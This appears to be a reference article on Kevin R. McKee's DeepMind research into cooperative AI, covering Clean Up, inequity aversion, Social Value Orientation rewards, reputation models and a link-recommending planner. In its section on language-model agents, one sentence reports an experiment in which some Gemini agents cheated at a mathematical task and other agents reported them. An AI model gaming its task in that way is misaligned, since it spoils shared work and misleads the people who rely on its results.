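# Kevin R. McKee's psychological approach to human–AI cooperation and alignment

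## The research programme and its place in DeepMind's work on cooperation

Kevin R. McKee is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, who uses ideas from social psychology to design and test artificial agents. McKee's research on cooperation asks what would make a learning program work well with others when their interests partly conflict, and what makes people willing to work with such a program. The ideas are spread over a series of papers, most of them with co-authors. (Kevin L. McKee is a different AI researcher.)

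McKee studied psychology and neuroscience and joined DeepMind in 2017. In a DeepMind interview, *Advocating for the LGBTQ+ community in AI research*, McKee traced the work on cooperative agents to a model of altruism from social psychology, in which people consider the outcomes of those around them as well as their own. In McKee's example, someone buying lunch for a friend skips the sandwich shop the friend hates and looks for one they both like. McKee called this "reward sharing". McKee now leads evaluations for Google DeepMind's AI for Education team, according to the ASU+GSV Summit speaker profile *Kevin McKee*. The work ranges from expert assessments of how well models teach to large randomised trials of AI tutoring.

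### Social dilemmas and agents that learn

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives it the payoffs below, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

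| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Column does, Row earns half a point more by defecting. Column faces the same payoffs. So both defect and earn nothing, although they would have earned a point each if both had cooperated.

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. This class excludes chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and any game in which all the players share a single score.

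A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect more reward. It observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to higher totals. In a game, this number is normally the points the agent scores. Designers can add a further term inside the agent, called an intrinsic reward, and the agent then learns from the sum of the two.

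### Clean Up

Several of McKee's studies use a task called Clean Up, which is closer to real dilemmas than a single choice between two labelled options. Five players move around a small grid with an apple orchard in one part and a river in another. Each apple is worth one point to whoever collects it. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level of waste they stop growing. Players can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but its reach is short, so they have to leave the orchard and stop collecting apples to use it. The new apples go to whoever is in the orchard. Players can also fine one another with a second beam, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

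One play of the game, an episode, lasts 1,000 steps, and each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which new waste appears with a probability of one half on every step until it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans. The usual measure of success is collective return, the total reward the group earns in one episode.

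Hughes and colleagues tested whether Clean Up is a social dilemma, because the rules alone do not make this obvious. They removed the cleaning action from some agents, gave the rest a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean, and compared what the two kinds earned as the number of cleaners varied. The results fit a social dilemma, because a group of cleaners earned more than a group of free-riders, but once some players were cleaning, an individual earned more by collecting apples instead of cleaning.

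Clean Up is also hard for a second reason, which the two-by-two table does not show. Eating an apple rewards a player immediately, while the benefit of cleaning comes later and goes mostly to other players. A learning program has to connect an action with a benefit many steps away while four other programs are also changing their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents, each pursuing its own points, fail to learn this connection.

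### From the effective matrix to an added reward

People often do manage it, and McKee explains this with interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed. The theory distinguishes the "given matrix", which contains the payoffs set by the rules of the game, from the "effective matrix", which guides a person's actions. Each person turns the first into the second by adjusting the payoffs to reflect their preferences about how they and others should fare. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore not be making a mistake, because the dilemma may not exist in their effective matrix.

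The next table applies the transformation to the table above, showing Row's given payoffs and then three versions of Row's effective payoffs. An altruistic Row cares only about Column's points, a competitive Row about the lead over Column, and an even-handed Row about the sum of their points.

| Outcome | Given | Altruistic | Competitive | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
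| Only Row cooperates | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Only Row defects | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The competitive Row still defects and has more to gain from it than before. The altruistic and even-handed Rows now do better by cooperating, whatever Column does.

Nothing so strong as full altruism is necessary. Suppose Row values each outcome at

own payoff + *k* × partner's payoff

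where *k* is the weight Row gives to Column's points. If Column cooperates, Row compares 1 + *k* with 1.5 − 0.5*k*. If Column defects, the comparison is between −0.5 + 1.5*k* and 0. In both cases cooperation wins as soon as *k* exceeds one third. Two players who each count the other's point as worth more than a third of their own will therefore both cooperate, and both end up richer in the game's own points than two selfish players. But if only Row has this preference, Row loses half a point and Column walks away with 1.5. A social preference can solve the dilemma for a group and still expose the individual who holds it.

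Nobody could write out such a table for Clean Up, which has a thousand steps and an enormous number of possible positions, but the same formula applies. The game supplies the agent's own points, and the designer programs the second term, *k* × partner's payoff, as an intrinsic reward that the agent receives during play. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) drew this parallel explicitly in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. The game's reward corresponds to the given matrix, the added term to the transformation, and the sum to the effective matrix. Their own added term is instead based on Social Value Orientation, which expresses as an angle how an agent prefers rewards to be divided between itself and others.

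### Guilt and envy as reward terms

DeepMind had tried a related idea two years earlier. McKee was the ninth of twelve authors on the inequity-aversion paper by Hughes and colleagues, so it is better read as the group's starting point than as McKee's own theory. It took a model of fairness from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt and turned it into an intrinsic reward. For agent *i* in a group of *N*, the quantity to maximise is

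*uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − α/(*N*−1) · Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N*−1) · Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0)

where *r* stands for a player's points and the sums run over the other players. The α term takes reward away from an agent that is behind the others, and the β term from one that is ahead. Colloquially, α measures envy and β measures guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which are very unequal weights. An agent 8 points behind each of its four partners would lose 40, and one 8 points ahead of each would lose 0.4.

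Players in Clean Up collect points at different moments, so comparing their rewards at any single step would mean little. Each agent therefore compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents earned a far higher collective return than ordinary agents, and two of the five came to clean large amounts of waste regularly. Hughes and colleagues attributed this to the speed of the guilt signal. An agent that is ahead loses reward immediately, and the quickest way to stop the loss is to clean, since cleaning produces apples for the others. The benefit vanished when the researchers delayed the signal, which is good evidence that timing matters and that a general incentive to be nice would not have been enough.

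Envy did not help in Clean Up, but it did in a companion game, Harvest, where apples grow back only if players leave some unpicked nearby. A single envious agent among five could make harvesting sustainable by fining those who overpicked. Fines can teach agents to hold back, which is all that Harvest requires, but they do not make cleaning the river in Clean Up more attractive. The group in Harvest also lost much of its reward to fines.

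A simpler remedy would be to reward every agent for the group's total. Hughes and colleagues rejected it partly because they wanted to study how cooperation arises among individuals, which a shared reward takes for granted. They also had practical objections. An agent can be rewarded for work that others did, a problem that grows with the size of the group, and agents trained this way adapt too closely to their particular partners. The group's reward may also be unavailable in realistic settings, for example because of privacy. This last argument is weak, since their own agents could observe every player's smoothed rewards at every step.

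The paper acknowledged a more serious flaw, which was that the guilty agents were easy to exploit. Cooperation in Clean Up depended on filling the group with them. The lone cooperator in the two-player example had the same problem, and it leaves open which mixture of preferences a group should have.

### What *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* asked for

By 2020 DeepMind researchers were arguing that such questions deserved their own field. McKee was one of eight authors of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, whose lead author, Allan Dafoe, was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. They complained that the celebrated successes of multi-agent research, in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, were all in games of pure conflict, where players have no reason to cooperate. A rough citation count supported them. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed around 10–15% of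 their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, against 2% for economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare even among very simple games. The overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each contain some common interest.

Dafoe and colleagues asked researchers to turn to games that permit cooperation, and named four things that cooperation may need: understanding of other agents, communication, credible commitments, and institutions, among which they counted norms and reputation systems. McKee's psychological work bears mostly on understanding and institutions. The paper described reputation as a kind of collateral that a person stands to lose by cheating, and McKee later modelled how concern for reputation sustains cooperation in human groups. The paper also distinguished the perspective of an individual trying to cooperate from that of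 a social planner, who tries to improve the outcome for a whole population. McKee has also worked from the planner's perspective, with a program that recommends changes to the links between people.

Dafoe and colleagues called for psychology most clearly when they discussed groups that mix humans and machines. Self-driving cars that coped well with other autonomous vehicles had struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. Dafoe and colleagues concluded that machines meant for human partners should take account of how people think, what they expect and which culture they come from. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) studied one part of this, the impressions people form of AI systems, in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*.

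Dafoe and colleagues treated alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a machine should want what its human principal intends, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one among several parties whose wishes all count. The research on cooperation they proposed would take the parties' fundamental preferences as given. McKee's agents do not fit this division well, because the experimenter chooses their preferences so that the group will cooperate. His method applies a tool from alignment, setting an agent's preferences, to the problem of cooperation.

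The paper also warned that cooperation can do harm, as when firms collude on prices at their customers' expense. Clean Up cannot reveal this kind of harm because everyone the outcome affects is a player, so a higher collective return never harms outsiders.

### Groups of language-model agents

DeepMind's interest in cooperation has since moved towards groups of agents built on language models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expected AI agents to form their own economic layer, trading and coordinating faster than people can supervise, and discussed how auctions and other market designs might keep it steerable. Joel Leibo, a co-author, also worked on the 2018 and 2020 papers with McKee. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, went further and suggested that artificial general intelligence may arise through societies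 of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. Their essay appeared with the DeepMind Institute, a platform that Google and Google DeepMind researchers started to discuss such ideas, and whose pieces do not represent Google's official view. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, described an experiment with 100 Gemini agents in which some cheated at their mathematical task and others reported the cheating. McKee is not an author of the economy paper or the essay. Language models have habits learned from human writing, which the agents in Clean Up lacked, but in both settings one agent's shortcut can spoil the work of the rest.

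McKee's contribution to this research rests on two claims. The first is that agents need social preferences, meaning some regard for how others fare, to cooperate when interests conflict. The second is that people's perceptions of an agent affect whether they cooperate with it.

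## Giving agents preferences about how rewards are shared

### The reward angle

To build Social Value Orientation (SVO) into an agent, McKee and colleagues first needed a number for how a group is dividing its rewards. They used the angle

θ = atan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

An agent that takes everything observes an angle of 0°. Equal shares give 45°, and an agent that earns nothing while the others earn something observes 90°. Only the ratio counts, so rewards of 3 and 1 give the same angle as rewards of 30 and 10. Each agent also has a fixed target angle, which is its SVO, and learns to maximise

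*U* = own reward − *w* · |target angle − θ|

where *w* sets how much the agent loses for missing its target. The researchers called agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those at 45° prosocial and those at 90° altruistic. The scale that psychologists use continues below zero, to competitive people who want to come out ahead, but this study left them out.

Suppose an agent earns 3 points while the others average 1, its target is 45° and *w* is 0.2. In radians, the observed angle is atan(1/3) = 0.322 and the target is 0.785. The gap of 0.464 gives a penalty of 0.093, so *U* = 2.907. The unit matters because the same gap in degrees is 26.6, which would reduce *U* to −2.3. An agent that earned 1 while the others averaged 3 would receive the same penalty, since its angle would be equally far above 45°. This kind of prosocial agent is therefore penalized for unequal shares, whatever the total.

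Even a penalty of 0.093 can outweigh the reward from apples, which are worth one point each, because the agent can incur the penalty on every step but collects apples only occasionally. With *w* at 0.2, a 90° agent that kept everything for itself would lose about 0.31 per step, or 314 over an episode of 1,000 steps. That is far more than the few dozen apples a typical agent collects.

The formula has an oddity at 0°. An individualistic agent ought to be indifferent to the others, but this one loses reward whenever they earn anything, which makes it slightly competitive. A later version by Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, with McKee as a co-author, removes the problem:

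*U* = own reward · cos(target angle) + mean reward of the others · sin(target angle)

At 0° this is the agent's own reward. Apart from its scale, it is the same as the earlier rule of own payoff + *k* × partner's payoff, where *k* is the tangent of the target angle. The weight of one third that was enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to a target of about 18°. At 45° both rewards count equally, so only their total matters to the agent.

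### HarvestPatch and the training populations

McKee and colleagues trained their agents in Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. An apple can regrow only while another uneaten apple remains within three squares, and the patches are too far apart for apples in one to affect regrowth in another. A patch therefore recovers as long as one apple is left, but permanently stops producing apples once an agent eats the last one. That agent gains a point immediately, while the whole group loses every apple the patch would have produced later.

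Each population had 30 agents, and the program drew five of them at random for each episode, so an agent kept meeting new groups. For each game, the researchers trained 12 homogeneous populations, in which all agents had the same target, with four populations each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 heterogeneous populations, with targets drawn from normal distributions. These distributions had five means from 15° to 75° and four standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°, with four populations for each combination. The researchers set *w* to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Clean Up because those values had worked best for uniform altruists, which if anything favoured the homogeneous populations.

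The table gives the average results after training had settled. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earn the same positive amount, and 0 means that one agent earns everything. The returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, since dividing them by 30 gives figures close to the reported individual medians.

| Population | Mean SVO | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality |
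|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Homogeneous | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Homogeneous | 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Heterogeneous | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Heterogeneous | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Heterogeneous | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Heterogeneous | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Heterogeneous | 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

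Groups made up entirely of altruists had the highest return in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of it. Each of the five altruists prefers that the others get the apples, but some agent has to eat them, so the five preferences cannot all be satisfied. Most of the agents learned to support the group and got their reward from the intrinsic term, while a minority learned to eat the apples, against their own preference. McKee and colleagues considered this a failure of training, since such specialists keep to their role whichever group they are placed in.

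Collective return doesn't show this inequality, so the researchers used the median return, which is what the agent in the middle of the population earns. It averaged 27.8 in heterogeneous populations and 15.8 in homogeneous ones in HarvestPatch (p < 0.001), and 14.4 and 4.2 in Clean Up (p = 0.020). They concluded that diverse populations produce more general, better-performing agents.

### Diversity or a higher average?

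The comparison confounds diversity with average preference, which also differed between the populations and has a large effect on reward. In Clean Up, heterogeneous populations earned almost nothing at means up to 45°, then 319 at 60° and 1,939 at 75°. The researchers trained no homogeneous population at 60° or 75°. The claim about diversity needs a comparison with a homogeneous population at 75°, which might well have escaped the altruists' trap because each member would still want some apples for itself.

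The two kinds of population share only one mean, 45°. At that mean, the heterogeneous populations earned 15% more in HarvestPatch, but their returns varied too much (a standard deviation of 236 around a mean of 764) for the difference to be convincing. Equality was nearly the same. In Clean Up both kinds failed, with 6.3 and 1.1 points spread over 30 agents. The altruists also account for much of the gap in median returns. In HarvestPatch the average agent in the uniform 0° and 45° populations earned about 20 and 22 points, with nearly equal shares, so the altruists' unequal results must have pulled the homogeneous figure down to 15.8.

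A more direct test compares populations with the same mean SVO but different spreads. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread raised the median return slightly, mainly when the mean was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). In Clean Up, spread had no significant effect (p = 0.30). All the spreads were fairly narrow, so the experiment could have missed a benefit from greater diversity. Most of the improvement seems to come from a high average SVO that stops short of pure altruism.

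The evidence that an agent's angle changes its behaviour is stronger. The researchers took one successful population from each game, with a mean of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from the others, which stopped them from stripping a patch together. In Clean Up, each additional degree was associated with about 1.7 more units of pollution cleaned per episode. Agents with higher targets also left for the river while apples were still in view. The agents learned these habits from a preference about shares, without anyone programming them.

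### Varied partners as preparation for people

McKee and colleagues also wanted diversity because people differ in how much they care about others, and an agent that has trained with many kinds of partner should be better at anticipating and adapting to these differences. The 2020 study had no human participants. SVO is also hard to study in human groups playing Clean Up because it is a trait, and experimenters cannot easily change a trait in a one-hour session, as Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*.

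McKee and three co-authors tested parts of the argument in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021). They reported that even a little variety in the training environment made agents substantially more general, and that the size of the population affected how much its members differed in behaviour.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested agents with people in a simulated kitchen, where two players cook and deliver tomato soup and every delivery rewards both equally. The players' interests never conflict, but coordination is still hard. An agent that has only played with copies of itself may always step left to get past its partner, and then get stuck when a person steps right.

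Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. First they trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself and from a different random starting point, so that the agents developed different habits. They kept untrained, half-trained and fully trained snapshots of each agent. In the second stage, they froze all the snapshots and trained a new agent to work with every one of them. Since the frozen partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

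In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute episodes with agents trained in different ways, and after every second episode said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams that included the new agent delivered more soup than teams with any of three rivals (p < 0.001 in each case). One rival had trained with copies of itself, one in a population that learned together, and one with a program that imitated human players. Participants also preferred the new agent to all three, though only narrowly to the one trained with the imitation program (p = 0.047). That program had learned from only half of 25 recorded games, and more human data might have closed the gap.

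Variety in skill mattered most. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with only the finished partners, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per episode. Increasing the number of partner agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and a further increase to 128 added almost nothing. These results support the idea that varied partners prepare an agent for people, but the partners varied in skill and habit and all had the same goal. The researchers also warned that their method does not guarantee that an agent's behaviour will suit its partner's preferences or welfare, and suggested adjusting agents with data on human preferences before release.

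Madhushani and colleagues also studied variety in social preferences, but without human participants. They trained four agents with target angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, stopped their learning, and then trained a new, selfish agent to score as high as it could against them. They trained a second new agent against selfish agents. Both new agents then played several games with unfamiliar partners, with scores scaled so that the best agent in each test received 1 and the worst 0.

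In Stag Hunt, where cooperating pays best only if the partner also cooperates, the newcomer trained with varied partners scored 0.876 and the other 0.856. It did worse than the other in Chicken, where the worst outcome comes when both players take the risky option (0.696 against 0.745), and in the prisoner's dilemma (0.738 against 0.777). Madhushani and colleagues attributed part of the failure in the prisoner's dilemma to the varied agents, each of which had learned either to always cooperate or to always defect. Defecting pays best against both, so the newcomer never learned to deal with partners who return cooperation and punish defection. People often play this way, so a mixture of agents with fixed dispositions is a poor substitute for human partners.

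### Where the preference comes from, and what the agent must know

In all these SVO experiments, the designer decides how much an agent should care about others' rewards. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, objected to choosing such preferences by hand and tried to evolve them instead. Each of their 50 agents had a small neural network that turned all players' recent rewards into an intrinsic reward. Agents learned within their lifetimes, while a slower process copied and mutated the networks of the more successful agents.

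When each agent's success depended on its own points and the program matched players at random, concern for others did not evolve. Groups in Clean Up ended with a return of about zero, as they did with no intrinsic reward. Free-riders earn more than cleaners, so selection works against the motive to clean. The result reversed when the program matched cooperative agents with one another, or when it gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and scored that network by the group's total. In both cases, groups did about as well as with the hand-designed inequity aversion.

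Evolution also produced different preferences for different games. In Clean Up, agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding, while Harvest required more complicated preferences. This counts against looking for one correct SVO, and McKee and colleagues left the best distribution for a given environment as an open question that evolutionary methods might answer. But a designer still has to choose the group's total reward as the goal. The failure under individual selection is more troubling, because it suggests that social preferences would tend to disappear if developers each kept the agents that earned the highest individual rewards.

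Another objection is that an SVO agent, like an inequity-averse one, has to know everyone else's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose pointed out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) that people cannot observe how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and that self-driving cars from rival manufacturers have no reason to share their objectives. They have each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees the others do. The agent then uses its estimate of the reward it would have received in their place wherever the social preference requires another player's reward.

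In Clean Up, these agents produced about as much as agents with access to the true rewards. With inequity aversion they produced more, and all five shared the apples and the cleaning roughly equally, while the most productive agents with access to true rewards split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest earned nothing. SVO did worse than the other preferences in Escape Room, where some players must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave. One version reached only about half the best possible score, partly because tuning had left it with a weak social term. In Commons Harvest, a game of restraint like HarvestPatch, agents with access to true rewards still earned the highest returns.

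Mohamed and colleagues used the weighted-sum form of SVO, so they did not test the original penalty on angles. Their agents still need to see what the others observe and do, at least during training. In the main experiments, every agent valued the same things equally. When two of the five players in Clean Up valued apples twice as highly, the group continued to cooperate, but those two received no larger share. An agent that judged a person's outcomes in this way would assume that the person values the same things equally.

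### Language models with an assigned orientation

Researchers have recently applied SVO to language models by stating the preference in the prompt instead of training it in. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), each model received an explanation of SVO and an SVO angle to represent while playing Port of Mars, a game in which players weigh personal gain against the upkeep of a shared system. The more selfish players asked for more than they offered in proposed trades far more often than the prosocial players did. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) assigned leaders angles ranging from competitive to altruistic and gave voters neutral personas.

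Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison with human behaviour in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. They used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns over a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the rest to the partner. Passing is risky because the partner may take next, but both players gain if the game goes on long enough. If nobody takes the pot in six turns, the players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

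Eight models first played without instructions about preferences. Most were far more predictable than people, and how the game ended had little effect on their play. The researchers then gave each model 56 SVO profiles from human participants, including each person's choices when dividing points with a stranger, and weighted the results by how common each profile was. This reduced the average error in matching human play by 25% in the first version and 36% in the second. Higher SVO angles generally made the models less likely to take the pot, as they do for people.

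The remaining errors were large. In the version that ends with nothing, six of the eight models were further from human behaviour than an agent that chose at random, even after conditioning. In the equal-split version, five models were closer to human behaviour than the random agent. Saponara and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off, so models that reason before choosing may behave differently.

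They also measured the models' own SVO with the standard questionnaire, and the answers were unstable. Reversing the order of the options changed the answers, and GPT-5.4 went from selfish to prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. On average, a model's measured SVO had no relation to how it played by default.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap when they tested three models on three social dilemmas and 15 sets of choice tasks, some of which measured SVO. Preferences inferred from the choice tasks did not consistently predict what the models did in the dilemmas, but preferences inferred from play in one dilemma helped to predict play in the others. McKee's reinforcement learning agents have the SVO angle built into what they learn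 to maximise, whereas a language model given an angle in a prompt receives it as an instruction, which it may follow well in one game and badly in the next. Watching a language model play is therefore a better way to learn how it will treat its partners than giving it a questionnaire.

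## Reputation and network links in human groups

Experimenters can change whether people recognise one another more easily than they can change people's SVO. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) varied this to compare learning agents with people in the same game, Clean Up. Their agents have a concern for reputation, which the model reduces to how much an agent has recently cleaned compared with its group.

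### A penalty for cleaning less than the others

Each agent receives the intrinsic reward

−α · max(group average − own contribution, 0) − β · max(own contribution − group average, 0)

An agent's contribution is a running count of the steps on which it cleaned, with older steps gradually counting for less. The values of α and β varied a little between agents and averaged about 2.71 and 0.18.

If the group average is 6, an agent that contributes 4 loses 2.71 × 2 = 5.42, while an agent that contributes 8 loses 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. The penalty for falling behind is therefore about 15 times the penalty for getting ahead by the same amount. The larger penalty represents the harm of a poor reputation, which makes a person less desirable as a partner, and the smaller one represents a dislike of being taken advantage of.

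The formula has the same form as inequity aversion but compares work instead of points. Its highest value is zero, which an agent gets by doing exactly the average amount of work, so standing out is never rewarded. If nobody cleans, everyone is at the average and nobody loses reward. Once one agent starts cleaning, the average rises and the idle agents begin to lose reward.

### Clean Up with and without identities

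McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in each of two conditions, identifiable and anonymous. Identifiable agents received information about the contributions of all five group members at every step. Anonymous agents received information only about cleaning within nine squares of them, so an agent in the orchard could easily miss what happened at the river. After training, the researchers divided each population into 24 groups of five and ran seven episodes with each group.

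They also recruited 120 people from a participant pool at University College London and divided them into 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups started with the anonymous condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and coloured bars showed how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and participants saw only their own bar. Each point was worth half a penny. The tutorials called the pollution "dirt" to avoid prompting people to think about the environment.

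The human version had longer episodes and faster-growing apples, so the researchers checked that it was still a social dilemma. They counted anyone who cleaned on at least 76 steps as a cooperator. When all five players cooperated, each collected 372 apples on average, while a lone free-rider among four cooperators collected 466. A lone cooperator collected 150, more than the 110 that players collected when all five free-rode. The dilemma for people therefore came from the temptation to free-ride, not from fear of being the only one to clean.

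Two further measures describe how the groups organised the work. Territoriality is 0 if all members use the same squares of the river and 1 if their areas never overlap. Turn-taking is a score averaged over all visits to the river in an episode. A player's visit scores 0 if they also made the previous visit, and 0.25 more for each visit by others since their last one, up to 1.

| Average per episode | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
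|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning (group) | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Collective return | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

All four differences were significant for both agents and people (p < 0.0001). The increase in cleaning is weak evidence for the model, because the model's design nearly guaranteed it. McKee and colleagues penalised agents for cleaning less than others and then showed them how much the others cleaned. They treated this result as a check that the model worked.

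Turn-taking is a better test because the formula doesn't specify where or when to clean. A group could keep everyone near the average by assigning each member a stretch of river, as some fishing communities divide up their waters. The agents took turns instead, and the people also shifted toward taking turns.

The human groups' turn-taking score rose by only 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the agents. Five players visiting the river in random order, each equally likely to be next, would average about 0.59, so the human score of 0.62 is little evidence of an organised rota. People may simply have shared the cleaning more evenly when others could see who was doing it. The model may also favour rotation more than the formula suggests, because a contribution loses half its weight in about 23 steps, so an agent that leaves the river soon falls behind whoever is cleaning now.

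Groups that took turns more earned more, among both agents and people. Turn-taking statistically accounted for 47% of the gain in return from identifiability among agents and 29% among people. But nobody assigned groups to take turns, so the players' skill might explain both the turn-taking and the higher earnings.

### The 2025 version

Hughes and colleagues published a new version of the study in 2025, without McKee as an author. It uses the same experiment but is more careful about what explains the results. They do not claim that only their kind of model could fit, or that people necessarily cooperated because of reputation, but they do think the earlier models fit less well. An agent with inequity aversion or a social value orientation responds to how rewards are distributed, regardless of who receives them, so hiding identities should not affect it.

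The caution is justified because people who only wanted to do their fair share, and didn't care what others thought, would also try to keep up with the average. Players could also use the coloured bars to decide whom to fine. A questionnaire after the game gives some support to the reputation explanation. On a seven-point scale, participants' concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. This suggests that the conditions changed how much people cared about their reputation, but that concern may not have caused the extra cleaning.

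The new version overstates its result when it concludes that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in this setting. Anonymous groups did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as much.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest that turn-taking emerged because it is easier to discover. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner come back can learn that apples will soon become scarce unless someone else goes to the river. Territories are harder to find by trial and error because an agent moving at random seldom stays within a small area, and five agents would have to do so at once.

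McKee and his coauthors acknowledge that the model assumes everyone already knows that cleaning earns a good reputation. A group that first had to work out which behaviour deserved approval would have a harder problem.

### A planner that recommends links

Reputation depends on what group members know about one another. Cooperation also depends on who interacts with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a social planner to change these connections.

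Sixteen people play on a network, and each interacts only with their neighbours, the players they are linked to. In every round, a player either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them. Cooperating costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. A player whose four neighbours all cooperate receives 0.40 from them, and keeps all of it by defecting or 0.20 by cooperating. If everyone defects, nobody earns anything.

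The planner then receives the current network and everyone's latest choice, and recommends links to add or remove. The players accept or refuse the recommendations, and the next round starts on the resulting network. A game lasts 15 rounds, though the players do not know this in advance.

The planner is a graph neural network, which takes in data arranged as points and the links between them. It combines the information about players and links in two passes, then assigns a probability to each possible recommendation. McKee and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which takes far more rounds than people could play, so they built simulated players from the behaviour of people in the study's comparison groups.

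Each simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its own disposition to cooperate, how many neighbours it had, and the number and share of them that were cooperating. Its chance of accepting a recommendation depended on whether the recommendation was to make or break a link and whether the other player had just cooperated. The researchers trained 30 copies of the planner from different random starting points, for up to 50 million rounds each. The copies learned similar strategies, and the researchers chose one of the best for the test with people.

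They compared it with three alternatives. In the first, the network never changed. In the second, a random planner recommended changing 30% of all possible links each round. In the third, a clustering planner, based on earlier research, first separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to one another.

| Condition | Groups | People | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
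| Static network | 11 | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 208 | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | 176 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 208 | 77.7% |

Across the 48 groups (768 people), cooperation began at 69.5%. It rose during the game only in groups with the trained planner, which also kept inequality low.

### Small neighbourhoods for defectors

The trained planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking links between two defectors. As the game went on, it recommended forming fewer links between cooperators and defectors and breaking more. In the first four rounds, the average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with cooperators, compared with 0.9 in the last four.

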